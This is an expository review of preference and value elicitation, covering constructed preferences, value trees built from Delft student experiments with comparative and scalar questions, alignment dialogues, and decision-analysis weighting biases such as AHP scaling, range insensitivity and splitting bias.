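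Finally, we can treat the preference as something the person constructs while answering. On this view, they start from whatever the question makes prominent, such as a prize or a torn cover, and work out an answer from there, rather than looking up a stored value for each bet or chatbot answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic say we need not call the result irrational, since people have limited time and attention and have to simplify.

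Constructed preferences can still be stable. People may use the same method each time and get the same result, and some options are so much better that any reasonable method favors them. The kidney questions with more than 99% stability may be examples. The theory matters more in practice for hard trade-offs, where whether an analyst asks first about a drink's enjoyment, price or healthiness may affect how the person weighs them. People's answers can also depend on how they will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgment because they knew their answers would train an AI system and wanted it to learn certain norms.

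### Why prediction does not settle what the person values

A model with separate weights for comparisons and ratings could predict all of a person's responses without determining which chatbot answer a program should give them. Both sets of weights correctly describe how the person responds, but the program has to use one set or some combination of them.

If we assume that each format distorts a set of true weights, the answer the program should give depends on how large we assume each distortion is. Suppose the accuracy weight in each format is a true weight plus a bias. If the two biases cancel out, the true weight is halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65. Answer A then scores 6.9 and B 7.05, so the program should give B. If ratings instead distort the weight twice as much as comparisons, in the opposite direction, the true weight is 0.7. A then scores 7.2 and B 6.9, so the program should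 give A.

Both versions predict the same comparisons and ratings. With more answers of either kind, we could estimate 0.8 and 0.5 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of the 0.3 difference comes from each bias. The true weight is not identified, in the sense defined in the first section. An analyst can determine it only by adding an assumption about which format is closer to the truth, and accurate predictions from the model are not evidence for that assumption.

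Other evidence can make one assumption more reasonable than another. If the person often regrets choosing accurate but brief answers, their comparisons probably give too much weight to accuracy. If they rate long answers highly and later discover mistakes in them, their ratings probably give accuracy too little weight. Using this evidence requires deciding which later reactions count, because the person's satisfaction with an answer may change in the week after reading it.

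The program can also tell the person that they preferred A but rated B higher, and ask which they would rather have received. They may notice that they misread something, or explain that they want brief answers at work and detailed ones at home, in which case the model didn't account for where they were. The wording and setting of this question can still affect their reply, but it has an advantage over the earlier answers because the person gives it knowing that the two formats led them to different conclusions.

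## A weighted tree of choices and values, filled in by two kinds of question

The chatbot example in the last section used scores for the accuracy and detail of two answers, and a weight for each attribute. A program that helps someone keep up a healthy habit needs similar information about how water and soda affect the things the person cares about, and whether being at a party changes those effects. In 2023, five bachelor's students at TU Delft each tested a different way of collecting this information for the same simple model.

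They called the weighted tree from the first section a behavior tree. Roboticists use that name for a diagram that controls how a machine switches between tasks, but the Delft tree only records effects.

### Links, contexts and sums

The tree starts with a decision, such as what to drink, and branches into the options, water and soda. Each option links to every value the researchers considered relevant, in this case health, enjoyment and social acceptance. A link's weight is −10 for a very negative effect, −5 for a negative effect, 0 for none, 5 for a positive effect and 10 for a very positive effect.

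Krupskis gives a context such as a party a separate link for each combination of drink and value, so a party can make water less enjoyable without changing how enjoyable soda is. To find out how a drink affects a value at the party, the program adds the party's weight for that combination to the drink's usual weight.

The party's weights come from asking the same question twice, once in general and once about the party, and storing the difference. *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation* (Voorneveld, 2023) describes someone for whom water usually has a slightly positive effect on enjoyment (5) but a very negative one at a social event (−10), so the link from the event gets a weight of −15. Context weights can therefore range from −20 to 20, although the sum of the general and context weights must stay between −10 and 10.

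Here is a complete tree for one imaginary person:

| Value | Water, usually | Change at a party | Water at a party | Soda, usually | Change at a party | Soda at a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Enjoyment | 5 | −10 | −5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Social acceptance | 5 | −10 | −5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The program now has three totals for each drink at the party, but it can't recommend one without a rule for trading health off against enjoyment and social acceptance. Krupskis and Voorneveld don't give such a rule, and neither do Mendez (2023), in *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, or Kastelein (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*. Soda wins at the party by 10 points to 0 if all three values count equally, but water wins by 10 to 0 if health counts double.

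One of Voorneveld's participants noticed this gap and suggested adding a number for each value's importance relative to the others. Without such numbers, nobody can check whether the tree predicts what people drink. The students tested only whether people agreed with the weights.

### One rating sets one link

A scalar question concerns one option and one value. Mendez asked people how strongly they agreed with statements such as "It is enjoyable to drink water". "Strongly disagree" set the weight of the link from water to enjoyment to −10, "neutral" to 0 and "strongly agree" to 10. Since each answer sets one link's weight, the tree can store any combination of weights.

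But the wording doesn't quite match the scale. Someone who finds water neither pleasant nor unpleasant could reasonably disagree that it is enjoyable, and the tree would then record a negative effect. Someone certain that water is mildly pleasant could strongly agree. Kastelein's question, "How enjoyable is drinking water, in general?", had a similar problem, because its lowest answer, "Not at all enjoyable", means a lack of enjoyment, not dislike. Voorneveld avoided this by using the labels of the weights as the answers, from "very negative" to "very positive".

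Scalar questions also don't stop people from comparing. In a scenario about eating out with friends, Voorneveld asked how nutritious food and processed food each affect a person's wealth. At an expensive restaurant both options cost a lot, so both should get −10. But some participants were thinking about the small difference between the two, which implies a weight of 0. They noticed this only when they saw the finished tree, and then changed the weights.

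### One comparison sets two links

Krupskis asked comparative questions such as "How enjoyable is drinking water compared to drinking sodas in general?", with five answers from "much less" to "much more". An answer worth x points sets two links, giving x to the option named first and −x to the other. For example, "much more" gives water 10 and soda −10.

The four scenarios covered drinks, evening exercise, food and bedtime, and included 14 pairings of a scenario with a value. Asking about each pairing both in general and in context takes 28 comparative questions, half as many as the 56 scalar questions it would take.

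The saving limits what the tree can represent. Two links with five possible weights each can have 25 combinations, but a comparative answer can produce only five of them: 10 and −10, 5 and −5, 0 and 0, −5 and 5, and −10 and 10. The tree therefore can't record that a person enjoys both drinks or dislikes both. One of Krupskis's participants objected that their enjoyment of water was neutral, but under this rule water can have a weight of 0 only if soda has 0 too.

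Suppose someone's true weights for enjoyment are 5 for water and 10 for soda. They say water is somewhat less enjoyable than soda, so the tree stores −5 for water and 5 for soda. The order is right, but the negative weight wrongly implies that this person dislikes water. Correcting the tree means adding 10 to water's weight and 5 to soda's, a total change of 15 points.

No other answer would have helped. If the true weights are a and b, the total correction is

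|a − x| + |b + x| ≥ |a + b|

because the two differences always add up to a + b. With weights of 5 and 10, the person needs at least 15 points of correction whatever they answer. If all 25 combinations were equally common, the average minimum would be 8 points per pair of links. Comparisons leave the level open, and the x and −x rule fills it in by assuming that the two weights average zero.

Contexts make this worse. Krupskis gives the example of someone comparing a run with a film on a rainy evening. If they answer that running is "much less healthy" in that weather, the tree records that watching a film has become much more healthy, even though rain doesn't change how healthy it is to watch a film.

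The rule also assumes that reversing a question reverses the answer. Krupskis cites research suggesting that people focus on the option they are asked about and neglect the one it is compared with. His questions always named the healthy option first, so any such bias would have affected all 28 answers the same way.

With three options, the rule can give one option conflicting weights even when the person's answers are consistent. Suppose they say that water is somewhat less enjoyable than soda, which gives water −5 and soda 5. They then say that soda is much less enjoyable than juice, which gives soda −10 and juice 10. These answers put juice first and water last, but soda now has two weights. If the program keeps the newer one, soda has −10 and water −5, so the tree ranks water above soda, contrary to the first answer. Averaging soda's weights gives −2.5, which preserves the order in this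 case but is no better justified. The students never encountered the problem because each of their scenarios had only two options.

### Storing the difference instead

A simple repair is to store the answer as a difference between the two weights and ask for one rating to fix the level, as in the joint fit described earlier:

weight of water = rating of soda + (water minus soda)

If the person rates soda at 10 and says that water is 5 points less enjoyable, water gets 5, and both weights are now correct.

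With three drinks, soda now has only one weight, because both comparisons use the same number. If the rating of soda were 2 points too high, all three weights would be 2 points too high, but the gaps between them would stay the same, so the error wouldn't change which drink the model ranks highest.

The repair doesn't save any questions. Two options need one comparison and one rating, and three options need two comparisons and one rating, the same number of answers as with ratings alone. The comparative questionnaire was half as long because it left out half of the information. One answer on a five-point scale can distinguish at most five of the 25 possible cases for two options.

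The program also needs a separate rating for each value, because it can't infer whether soda is healthy from how enjoyable it is. It needs another rating for the party. Suppose the person says that soda is usually 5 points more enjoyable than water, but 10 points more enjoyable at a party. Soda may have become more enjoyable, water less enjoyable, or both, and rating the enjoyment of either drink at the party would show which.

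A program that only ever chooses between water and soda could do without the ratings, because only the difference between the two weights affects its choice. The x and −x rule would be harmless there as long as the program never used the weights separately. The rule does harm when a third drink or "no drink" is an option, or when the program's explanation tells someone who likes water that they dislike it. Krupskis himself identified the mismatch between the tree, which stores a separate weight for each option, and his questions, which asked about the options together. His poster recommends a model that can store and display comparisons.

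### Weights that stop at −10

Some of Krupskis's participants couldn't set weights low enough to express their preferences. One found running unpleasant, unsafe and uncomfortable on any day and gave it the lowest weight for all three. Rain made it worse, but the participant said, "I have no way to express it as the values are capped at -10". Another wanted to lower the weights for safety and enjoyment further in the rain but couldn't.

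Voorneveld's wider range for contexts doesn't solve this problem. A context can change a weight by up to 20 points, but the sum still has to stay within the scale. If running already has −10 for comfort, rain can only raise that weight.

Krupskis suggests removing the limits. People could then record any change, but they would lose the labels that give the numbers a meaning. It isn't clear what −25 for comfort would mean if −10 is already "very negative", and two people could use such numbers very differently. Another solution is to ask about the change directly: "Is running in the rain more or less comfortable than running on a dry day, and by how much?" The answer is what the link from the context should contain, and the person doesn't have to fit both situations onto one scale.

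Asking directly also avoids subtracting one uncertain answer from another. If someone's general rating and their rating for rain each have a typical error of 3 points, and the errors are independent, the difference between the ratings has a typical error of about 4.2 points.

### Five conditions with fifteen people each

The students compared five conditions. Krupskis built a graphical interface that asked comparative questions, and Mendez built one that asked scalar questions. Kastelein built a chatbot that asked scalar questions, and Vizuroiu built one that asked comparative questions (*Accuracy of textual interfaces using comparative questions to elicit personal value-related information*, 2023). Voorneveld's interface read scalar questions aloud, and she typed in the spoken answers herself so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the results.

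Fifteen people in each condition answered the questions for all four scenarios, and a program or a researcher turned their answers into trees. Participants then looked at their trees and changed any weight that seemed wrong. The students counted how many weights each person changed and added up the absolute sizes of the changes. A smaller total was supposed to mean a more accurate tree.

| Interface and questions | Student | Weights changed (mean) | Total correction (mean) | Total correction (median) |
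|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical, comparative | Krupskis | 5.33 | 36.87 | 40 |
| Graphical, scalar | Mendez | 1.33 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Text, comparative | Vizuroiu | 0.80 | 9.67 | 0 |
| Text, scalar | Kastelein | 5.07 | 30.87 | 25 |
| Audio, scalar | Voorneveld | 3.60 | 13.50 | 5 |

Comparative questions led to much larger corrections than scalar ones in the graphical interfaces, but to much smaller corrections in the text interfaces. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the audio condition, one participant made 25 of the 54 changes, and six made none.

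Krupskis reports that the difference between the two graphical conditions is statistically significant, but his thesis has what seem to be placeholders, "asd" and "m", where the p-values should be. The claim is probably right, because a t-test using the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value below 0.001. The same test on the two text conditions also gives a p-value below 0.001, but the difference is in the opposite direction. The test assumes that the groups contain different people, which may not be quite true, since Kastelein reports that four people took part in all five studies. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain two such large and opposite differences. The studies more likely differed in ways other than the format of the questions.

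### The students test themselves

The five students also tried one another's interfaces. Each person skipped their own, so every condition had four participants. Mendez published the individual totals:

| Person | Graphical, comparative | Graphical, scalar | Text, comparative | Text, scalar | Audio, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | – | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | – | 25 | 110 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 70 | – | 0 |
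| 4 | 75 | 20 | – | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 30 | 55 | – |
| Mean | 50.5 | 17.5 | 55 | 40 | 2.5 |

On average, comparative questions now did worse in both kinds of interface. Their answers needed corrections of 50.5 points in the graphical interface, against 17.5 for the other kind of question, and 55 against 40 in the text interface. This removes the contradiction in the main results, and comparing conditions within the same small group is in principle a better design than comparing different groups.

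The individual figures support that conclusion for the graphical interfaces but not for the text interfaces. Three people used both graphical interfaces, and all three made much larger corrections after comparative questions than after scalar ones. Three people also used both text interfaces, but two of them made smaller corrections after comparative questions (10 points against 40, and 30 against 55). The average for the text interface depends heavily on person 2, who corrected 110 points after comparative questions and 25 after scalar ones.

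Kastelein points out that the students had expectations about how the interfaces would work, which may have influenced their answers and corrections. But they understood the trees better than the other participants, so they may have been more likely to notice a wrong weight. That could explain why the students' average correction was largest for the text interface with comparative questions, even though ordinary participants' average correction for that interface was one of their smallest (9.67).

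### Flaws in the comparison

A simpler explanation for Vizuroiu's low figure is that her participants checked their trees unsupervised. According to Krupskis, they worked alone, whereas he went through each weight with his participants. He had noticed in trial runs that people who worked alone said they were satisfied much sooner. Vizuroiu's poster reports that 7 of her 15 participants found mistakes, so the other 8 accepted every weight.

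If she used the same rule as Krupskis, those eight people agreed that the two options in each scenario had exactly opposite effects on every value. That is hard to believe, since many people would presumably call both water and soda socially acceptable, for example. Opposite weights are more common than they would be by chance, because each scenario set a healthy option against an unhealthy one. But if all 25 combinations were equally common, the 14 pairs of general weights alone would need at least 112 points of correction on average. Participants in the text condition made fewer than 10, and even Krupskis's supervised participants made 37. Some participants probably accepted weights they would not have chosen.

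A weakness of the whole method is that the students had no independent record of people's values, so they used the corrected tree as the standard of accuracy. Someone who sees a weight of 5 may leave it alone even though they would have said 8 if asked. Krupskis worried about the opposite error, that telling people to fix mistakes may make them doubt weights that were right. The size of the correction therefore depends on how people check a tree as well as on how good the tree is.

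The method also favors scalar questions, because a person checks the tree by judging whether the number on a single link is right, which amounts to answering a scalar question. The test therefore compares ratings with ratings in the scalar conditions, but comparisons with ratings in the comparative ones. As the last section showed, people can give conflicting answers in the two formats without making a mistake in either. A fairer test would ask participants which option they would choose in new situations and see which tree predicted their choices better, though this would require the missing rule for trading off values.

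Scalar questionnaires were also twice as long as comparative ones, and Kastelein says that some participants in every study became bored or found the questions time-consuming. Tired people may answer carelessly, which would lead to more corrections, or check their trees carelessly, which would lead to fewer. Krupskis states that people had 56 weights to check after comparative questions and 112 after scalar ones. The 112 is puzzling, since 56 questions that each set one link should produce 56 weights.

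Kastelein's total is probably too high for an unrelated reason. In three cases her system failed to store some answers correctly, and one participant typed a character that wasn't a number. She asked for the missing answers again during the check and recorded them as corrections, although the participants hadn't changed their minds.

The wording of the questions and scenarios differed between studies more than the students intended, as Kastelein and Voorneveld acknowledge. Some scenarios gave away the answers. Mendez's introduction to the drinks scenario described the sugary drink as unhealthier than water, "but you enjoy drinking it more", and then asked how enjoyable each drink was. Before asking about the party, Krupskis told people, "You are a huge fan of soda". Participants who didn't like soda had to decide whether to answer for themselves or for the person in the story, and they could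 have decided differently when they checked the tree. Voorneveld let people name their own unhealthy drink and social event. Her participants made the smallest changes, at 3.75 points per changed weight, compared with 6 to 12 in the other conditions, though she also let them change weights by any whole number.

People also disagreed about what period the weights covered. One of Krupskis's participants would have given watching films −10 for health if the question had been about long-term effects, but left it at 0 because the tree seemed to describe a single evening. Mendez found that some people emphasized long-term values over short-term ones, so their answers didn't match what they would do.

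The conditions differed in so many ways that the experiments can't show whether comparisons or ratings describe people's values better. The experiments also tested comparisons only with a poor way of storing them. The case against the x and −x rule is still strong, because it follows from the arithmetic. A better test of comparisons would repeat the experiments with stored differences, one rating per value, and the same wording and supervision in every condition.

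### From trees to alignment dialogues

The Delft tree belongs to a line of work on semantic user models, which describe a person using named things and the relations between them, such as "running reduces comfort". A user can read and correct such a model more easily than one that predicts behavior from statistical patterns. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, trace the approach to Pasotti, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, who arranged a person's activities in a hierarchy in 2017. A year later, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk added values to the hierarchy, specifying which values an activity promotes or demotes and how context changes those effects. The bachelor's students, supervised by Jonker and Chen, asked people for numbers to put on these links.

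All five students started from a fixed list of values and contexts, so their questions could change the weights in a tree but not add anything to it. Some of Voorneveld's participants thought that certain values made little sense in a scenario. A person may also skip a run for a reason that isn't on the list, such as having to look after a child.

Chen and colleagues study how an agent can discover such reasons through an alignment dialogue, a conversation meant to fit the agent's support to what the user needs or wants. The agent might ask, "What factors influenced your decision to skip your workout today?" The answers could reveal a missing context or value, which comparing or rating the existing options would not.

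Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to different styles of dialogue about an occasion when they hadn't followed their plans. One style used a series of "why" questions, based on an interview technique called laddering. The interviewer starts with a feature of the situation, asks what it led to, and keeps asking until the person mentions a value. For example, a person might say that it was raining, that running in the rain would have made them cold, and that they care about comfort. The other styles asked about the situation, the people involved and the person's values. The questions also ranged from free-answer to multiple-choice.

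Participants then rated their emotions, their experience of the dialogue, and how accurate and complete the agent's information was. Open questions let people give more detail but took more time and effort, which may have made the dialogue less pleasant. Multiple-choice questions seemed to limit what people could explain, and participants judged the resulting reasons less complete. People's answers covered personal difficulties, priorities and practical results as well as values.

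Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), includes this experiment and a focus group that discussed different designs for such dialogues. Questions that probed people's values often made participants feel judged or guilty, and some found explicit mentions of values annoying or passive-aggressive. The Delft students' measures covered usability and errors in the tree, so they would not have detected these reactions. A person can find a questionnaire easy to use, agree with every weight, and still resent an agent that asks how much they value their health just after skipping a run.

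Chen also studied how to pass the results of a dialogue on to other people, such as health professionals. A full transcript kept the details but took a long time to read. A summary list was quicker to read but risked oversimplifying, and an interactive diagram was a possible compromise. A weighted tree is an extreme form of summary, because a weight of −10 for comfort doesn't show whether the problem is the rain, an injury or old shoes.

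The dissertation ends with a prototype that stores what users say as triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object. During the conversation, it adds them to a graph of the user's circumstances and checks that graph against a second one containing medical and behavioral knowledge. If exercise would benefit someone, the system can suggest either the gym or a walk with friends, depending on their preferences, schedule and motives. The prototype shows that the parts can work together. But a triple such as "the gym promotes health" gives only the direction of an effect, and a walk with friends may promote health too. To choose between them when each has advantages, a program also needs the size of each effect and the importance of each value to the person.

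## How the wording of weight questions changes the weights

The Delft tree has no numbers for how much each value matters to the person. Decision analysts have collected such numbers, called importance weights, since the 1970s. They draw a value tree, which might divide "a good drink" into health, enjoyment and cost, and health into sugar and vitamins. They call the items at the ends of the branches attributes. They score each option on each attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores, as it was for the two chatbot answers, and the weights add up to 1.

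### Direct rating, swings and ratios

In direct rating, the analyst asks how important each attribute is. The person can give any numbers they like or divide 100 points among the attributes. If they give health 50 points, enjoyment 30 and cost 20, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In swing weighting, a person rates specific improvements. They imagine a drink that is at the worst level on every attribute and pick the attribute they would most like to move to its best level. That move gets 100 points. They then give fewer points to the next most valuable move, and so on. If moving health from worst to best gets 100 points, enjoyment 60 and cost 20, dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11.

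The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, uses pairwise ratios. For each pair of attributes, the person says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. The numbers have verbal labels: 1 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely.

### A worked AHP example

Suppose a person says that health is 3 times as important as enjoyment, enjoyment is 2 times as important as cost, and health is 4 times as important as cost. The analyst writes these ratios in a table, with their reciprocals below the diagonal, and takes the geometric mean of each row. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.66, gives the weights.

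| | Health | Enjoyment | Cost | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.63 |
| Enjoyment | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Cost | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Saaty's own method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

The answers are not quite consistent. If health is 3 times as important as enjoyment and enjoyment is twice as important as cost, health should be 6 times as important as cost, not 4. An answer of 6 would have given weights of 0.67 for health, 0.22 for enjoyment and 0.11 for cost.

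The consistency ratio measures the size of such conflicts. The analyst multiplies each number in the health row by the weight of its column, adds up the results and divides by the weight of health:

(1 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.238 + 4 × 0.137) / 0.625 ≈ 3.018

With perfectly consistent answers, the result would be 3, the number of attributes. Dividing the excess of 0.018 by the number of attributes minus one gives a consistency index of 0.009. Saaty divides this by the average index for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three attributes, to get a consistency ratio of about 0.016. By his rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

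This test is lenient. If we keep the ratios of 3 and 2, the answer about health and cost can be any whole number from 3 to 9 and still pass, although the weight of health rises from 0.59 to 0.71 over that range. An answer of 9 gets the same consistency ratio as an answer of 4, because both differ from 6 by a factor of 1.5.

A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. Someone who calls every pair equally important, perhaps because they have stopped thinking about the questions, gets a perfect ratio of 0. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports a similar result from an internet experiment with another method. Of the 373 people whose consistency was checked, all 36 who were perfectly consistent had made every attribute equally important. The ratio also can't show whether the person had a clear idea of what "important"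 meant.

A person's answers may be inconsistent because of the scale. Suppose a person finds health slightly more important than enjoyment and enjoyment slightly more important than cost. Since "slightly" stands for 3, consistency requires health to be 9 times as important as cost, which the scale labels "extremely". Many people would say "strongly" instead. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tried a balanced scale, on which "slightly" stands for 1.5 and "strongly" for 2.33. Two slight preferences then multiply to 2.25, which is close to the value for "strongly", and people's answers were more consistent overall.

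### Why a weight needs a range

"How important is health?" has no definite answer until we know how much the drinks differ in health. The same is true of cost. If prices run from €1.00 to €1.20, a cost score of 1 instead of 0 saves the person 20 cents. If they run from €1 to €6, it saves €5. A person who values every euro equally should give cost 25 times as many swing points in the second case. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of someone who says salary is their most important goal in choosing a job but wouldn't take a worse job for an extra ten Finnish marks.

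The same problem would arise if a program added importance weights to the Delft tree. "Health counts double" would have to mean that moving from −10 to 10 on health is worth twice as much as moving from −10 to 10 on enjoyment. People can judge this only if they know what a "very negative" effect on health includes.

In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) shows how ignoring an attribute's range can lead to a bad decision. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900, and the Accord is best on everything except price. The analyst gives the worst car on each attribute 0 points and the best 10, so a $200 difference in price becomes 10 points. The Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord. (The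 paper gives the Accord 0.3, apparently a misprint.) If the buyer fully adjusts the weights for the narrow range of prices, the weight on price falls to 0.18, and the Accord beats the Cavalier by 8.2 to 1.8.

In experiments, people adjust their weights too little when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and compared the changes in people's weights with the changes the theory requires. Their index of adjustment is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. According to Monat, it ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. People who gave ratios directly adjusted less than people whose weights the researchers inferred by regression.

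Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. Direct importance ratings hardly responded to the range, with an index of 0.12. Swing weighting reached 0.62, and trade-off questions, which are matching tasks like the one about traffic deaths, reached 0.63 to 0.78. Fischer's explanation is that weights respond more to the range when the question makes people compare the value of changes in different attributes. An analyst should therefore name the best and worst levels and ask about the move between them. Even this may not be enough, because with Monat's figures, an index of 0.62 would give price a weight of 0.51 for the car buyer, and the Cavalier would still score higher, by 5.07 to 4.94.

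People may make only small adjustments partly because they already have a range in mind. In a 1991 study by Beattie and Baron, which Monat describes, participants' weights did not change with the stated range in five of six experiments. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they had only the stated range to judge by.

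Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the evidence in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, as Monat reports, advised against methods that rely on judgments of importance. Monat proposes keeping those judgments but changing the scores. The person says which price would deserve 0 points and which would deserve 10, based on their experience rather than on the options available. For televisions costing $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, a buyer might give 0 points to $6,000 and 10 to $4,000. The televisions then score 4.75, 4.63 and 4.00, so small price differences produce small score differences.

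This protects the buyer from exaggerating a trivial difference, and adding another television doesn't change the existing scores. But it doesn't remove the need for a range. If the buyer had chosen $7,000 and $3,000, the same televisions would be half as far apart, and price would need twice the weight relative to the other attributes to have the same effect. A weight always has to match the endpoints of its scale, wherever they come from, so swing weights would not correct for the range twice, contrary to Monat's suggestion. The method works only if the buyer judges importance with their chosen endpoints in mind. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results give little reason to expect this, since weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others.

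### Dividing a value into branches

The way a tree divides objectives can change their weights even when the options and their ranges stay the same. An analyst can ask for the weight of health as a whole, or ask about sugar and vitamins separately and add the two weights. Both methods should give health the same weight. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, found that people gave more weight to an objective when the tree showed it in more detail. This splitting bias was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

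In data from Pöyhönen's thesis, one objective had four branches and the other had two. When people weighted the two objectives as wholes, the four-branch objective got about half the weight on average. When they weighted all six branches at once, its average share rose to 0.64. Equal weights on every branch would have given it 0.67, so the average was close to what we would expect from people with no preferences.

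Individuals differed from this average. One participant was almost perfectly consistent, giving the four-branch objective a weight of 0.77 as a whole and a total of 0.79 across its parts. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. If the same people answer both ways, a shift in the average shows that some of them were inconsistent, because consistent answers would give the same average both ways. But it doesn't show how many people shifted, or which ones.

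According to that study, this happens because people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes, and the analyst then makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone gives 100 points to health and 80 to enjoyment, so health gets a weight of 0.56. If the analyst replaces health with sugar and vitamins, the person may simply go down the list and give 100 to sugar, 90 to vitamins and 80 to enjoyment. The two parts of health then have 190 of the 270 points, a combined weight of 0.70.

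Some methods cause the problem even for a perfectly consistent person. SMARTER asks the person only to rank the attributes by importance, then assigns a standard weight to each rank: 0.75 and 0.25 for two attributes, and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three. Suppose the person's true weights are 0.6 for health and 0.4 for enjoyment. SMARTER gives health 0.75. If health is split into sugar, with a true weight of 0.35, and vitamins, with 0.25, enjoyment ranks first and gets 0.61. The total weight of health falls to 0.39, although the person's preferences haven't changed. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) warns about this effect of rank-based weights.

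Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a correction. They assume that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes they see, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Suppose a person cares equally about health and enjoyment, and health is split into four equally important parts. The true weights are 0.125 for each part of health and 0.5 for enjoyment, while equal division among the five attributes would give 0.2 each. If the person moves only halfway from equal division to their true weights, they give each part of health 0.1625 and enjoyment 0.35. Health then totals 0.65 instead of 0.5. An analyst who knew that the person had stopped halfway could double each weight's distance from 0.2 to recover the true weights.

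To estimate how far people adjust, Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes twice, once with all the attributes presented together and once going through the tree one branching at a time. The results were consistent with the assumption that people adjust too little, and the model produced corrected weights for each person. These corrected weights are only as reliable as that assumption, because we never observe the true weights, and a different starting point would lead to a different correction.

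A simpler safeguard is to ask both ways, show the person any difference and let them resolve it. Pöyhönen recommends such checks. Small experiments in her thesis suggest that people who have learned how the method works show less bias, but she calls the results very preliminary. *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2000) found no reports of these biases in real applications, which Pöyhönen attributes to nobody checking for them.

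### The same people with several methods

Comparing methods within the same group shows how much the question affects the weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's 1997 paper summarizes a 1991 study by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, who measured how well the weights from four methods correlated. Swing weighting agreed best with SMART, which gives 10 points to the least important attribute and works upwards. Pricing out, which asks how much money a change is worth, didn't correlate with any of the others. People also struggled to answer trade-off questions consistently.

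In their own experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, think of three jobs relevant to them and choose two to five attributes, such as salary. Each person then weighted the attributes using five methods in random order. For the AHP, each person used one of four versions, two with the usual scale and two with the balanced one. The table shows the ratio of people's highest weight to their second highest. Each range covers the group averages.

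| Method | Ratio of the top two attributes |
|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.23–1.45 |
| Trade-off questions | 1.36–1.56 |
| Direct rating | 1.31–1.62 |
| SMART | 1.46–1.83 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17–2.44 |
| AHP, usual scale | 3.76–3.93 |

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that the weights differ because people choose from a limited set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. The weights therefore depend heavily on the starting number. In Pöyhönen's example, a person rates four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 when starting from 10, as in SMART, but 70, 80, 90 and 100 when starting from 100, as in swing weighting. The order is the same, but the top attribute gets 7 times the weight of the bottom one in SMART and 1.4 times in swing weighting.

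The AHP results are the clearest evidence that people don't mean the numbers literally. Participants chose "strongly more important" 22% of the time when it stood for 5 and 18% of the time when it stood for 2.33. If they had been thinking about ratios, they should have picked different words when the numbers changed.

Stating the attribute ranges in the AHP questions made no difference, but this is weak evidence that ranges don't matter, because the participants had already entered the ranges and the other methods displayed them.

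All the methods ranked the same job first for 69% of participants and agreed on the complete order for 56%. Participants were about equally satisfied with each method's results. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, though they recommend using more than one. However, the methods disagreed on the best job for nearly a third of participants, even with only three jobs to choose from. That seems too many to ignore, particularly if a program asks once and never checks.

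In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) asked 146 students to weight attributes of public transport. People tend to give different attributes similar weights, and this tendency was weaker with the AHP than with SMART, swing weighting or dividing up points. Arranging the attributes in a tree and weighting one branching at a time also reduced it, whichever method the students used. Less equal weights aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because the AHP's scale treats "slightly" more important as a ratio of 3, which will spread out anyone's weights.

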